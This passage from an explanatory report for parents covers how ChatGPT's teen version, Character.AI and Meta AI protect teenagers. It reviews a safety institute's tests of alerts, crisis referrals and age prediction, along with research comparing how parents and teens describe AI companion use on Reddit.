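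That explains only part of the result. The institute's records show that only some of the accounts had passed the three-hour mark, yet none produced an alert. The institute does not give the number in each group, and the test involved few accounts. All four alerts came from paid accounts, whereas the new accounts were free, so the test cannot separate the effect of an account's history from that of a subscription. The evidence justifies warning parents not to rely on the alerts, but it does not establish what triggers them.

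OpenAI and the institute also disagree about crisis referrals. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports OpenAI's response that, according to its own data, users under 18 received more hotline information during the period. That could be true even if ChatGPT still misses a quarter of the cases that need a referral, because an increase in the total does not show how many cases were missed.

The institute cannot attribute every difference between its two rounds of testing to the teen version, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between them. The institute did not test voice conversations. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* says the institute keeps full editorial independence from its funders. Funding from OpenAI would be more likely to soften the institute's verdict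 than to make it this harsh.

Common Sense Media's view of the controls became much less favourable over the year. When they launched, its AI director, Robbie Torney, called them "a good starting point" in an OpenAI blog post quoted in MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. By August 2026, Torney and Radesky were arguing in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them.

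The advice on ChatGPT also changed. In October 2025 Common Sense Media said the chatbot worked best for learning and creativity, and advised against it only for emotional support. A year later Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said in KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* that he recommended teenagers not use it at all. He still told Fried that parents need to have strong conversations with their children about AI and find them other support.

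### Age checks, Character.AI and Meta

Teen protections apply only when a company treats the user as a teenager. OpenAI predicts users' ages from signals including their stated age, the topics they discuss and when they are active. The institute's testers registered some accounts as 19-year-olds and then told ChatGPT repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but over many days none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

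OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. Until then it applies some extra protections, but they are weaker than those in the teen version. This caution makes sense when the system might misclassify an adult, but it leaves a child who entered a false birth date less protected in the meantime. Parents can partly address this by checking the age on the account.

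Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, and that November it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The ban is stronger than anything OpenAI offers parents because it doesn't depend on a parent finding and setting up controls. It still depends on age assurance, since users can evade it with a false birth date if nothing else checks their age.

Meta AI is built into Instagram and WhatsApp, so parents cannot remove it by deleting a separate app. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Instructions written before the order may soon be out of date, so parents should check the current settings in the apps.

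### What parents notice and what they miss

Even with good controls, parents still have to interpret what they find. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared how parents and teenagers write about AI companions on Reddit. The researchers searched posts from January 2023 to July 2026 on six parenting forums and two teenage forums. They used a language model to pick out 1,628 relevant posts, of which 1,489 came from the teenage forums and 139 from the parenting ones.

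The researchers developed 20 categories for the ways people used companions, the risks and benefits they described, and how parents responded. A second language model sorted all the posts, and the researchers checked its work against their own coding of 100. The main results, as shares of each group's posts, were:

| Subject of the post | Teenagers | Parents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
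| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can see. A parent may catch a child using Character.AI past bedtime, and sexual messages stand out in a chat log. A conversation about a fight with a friend looks ordinary, even if the teenager now takes every such problem to a chatbot.

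Parents' responses fit this explanation. They described restricting access in 39% of posts, supervising use (often by reading chat logs) in 37%, and talking about rules or risks in 32%. One parent knew their daughter was deleting her chats, an easy way for a teenager to get around a parent who reads the logs.

The study suggests that some warning signs in Common Sense Media's guide are more useful to parents than others. Parents can see long hours of use, lost sleep and withdrawal. It is much harder to notice a teenager sharing secrets with a chatbot, which Ruiz called a red flag, or discussing problems only with it. A teenager could depend on a chatbot for support without showing any of the visible signs, so a parent who only watches for changes in behaviour may miss it.

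Teenagers can also describe risks themselves. They raised attachment about as often as parents did, and some mentioned problems parents did not, including chatbots that promoted unrealistic body ideals. Berkane and colleagues therefore recommend conversation over closer monitoring. They also caution against using their findings to justify outright restriction, since some teenagers have little other support.

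The percentages are shares of posts, not families, and Reddit users do not represent all teenagers or parents. Some of the parents were writing about much younger children. Only seven parenting posts (5%) mention emotional support as a benefit, and the language model's labels matched the human coders' only moderately well in that category.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that people often post in parenting forums because something has alarmed them. Parents who know their child talks to ChatGPT about friendships, but aren't worried, have little reason to write about it. The study shows that parents seldom discuss this use on Reddit, which is limited evidence that they don't know about it.

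In an earlier study, *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu, Cao and colleagues examined how adults judge young people's chatbot conversations after reading them. They interviewed 26 people, five of them in a pilot. The main study had eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Participants read excerpts from Character.AI chats that users aged 13 to 21 had donated.

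Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk after one worrying sign, such as flirtation or a mention of suicide. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. Parents also wanted notifications about more subjects, including sex, drugs and bullying, while the experts preferred to involve parents only in a crisis. Both groups saw some benefits, such as rehearsing real-life relationships. The sample is small, and the "experts" needed only a relevant degree or work experience, so they were not necessarily clinicians.

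A single flirtatious message is a reason to ask a teenager about the chat, and weeks of growing reliance on the chatbot are more worrying. But a parent who finds an explicit statement about suicide should act at once, without waiting for a pattern or an alert.
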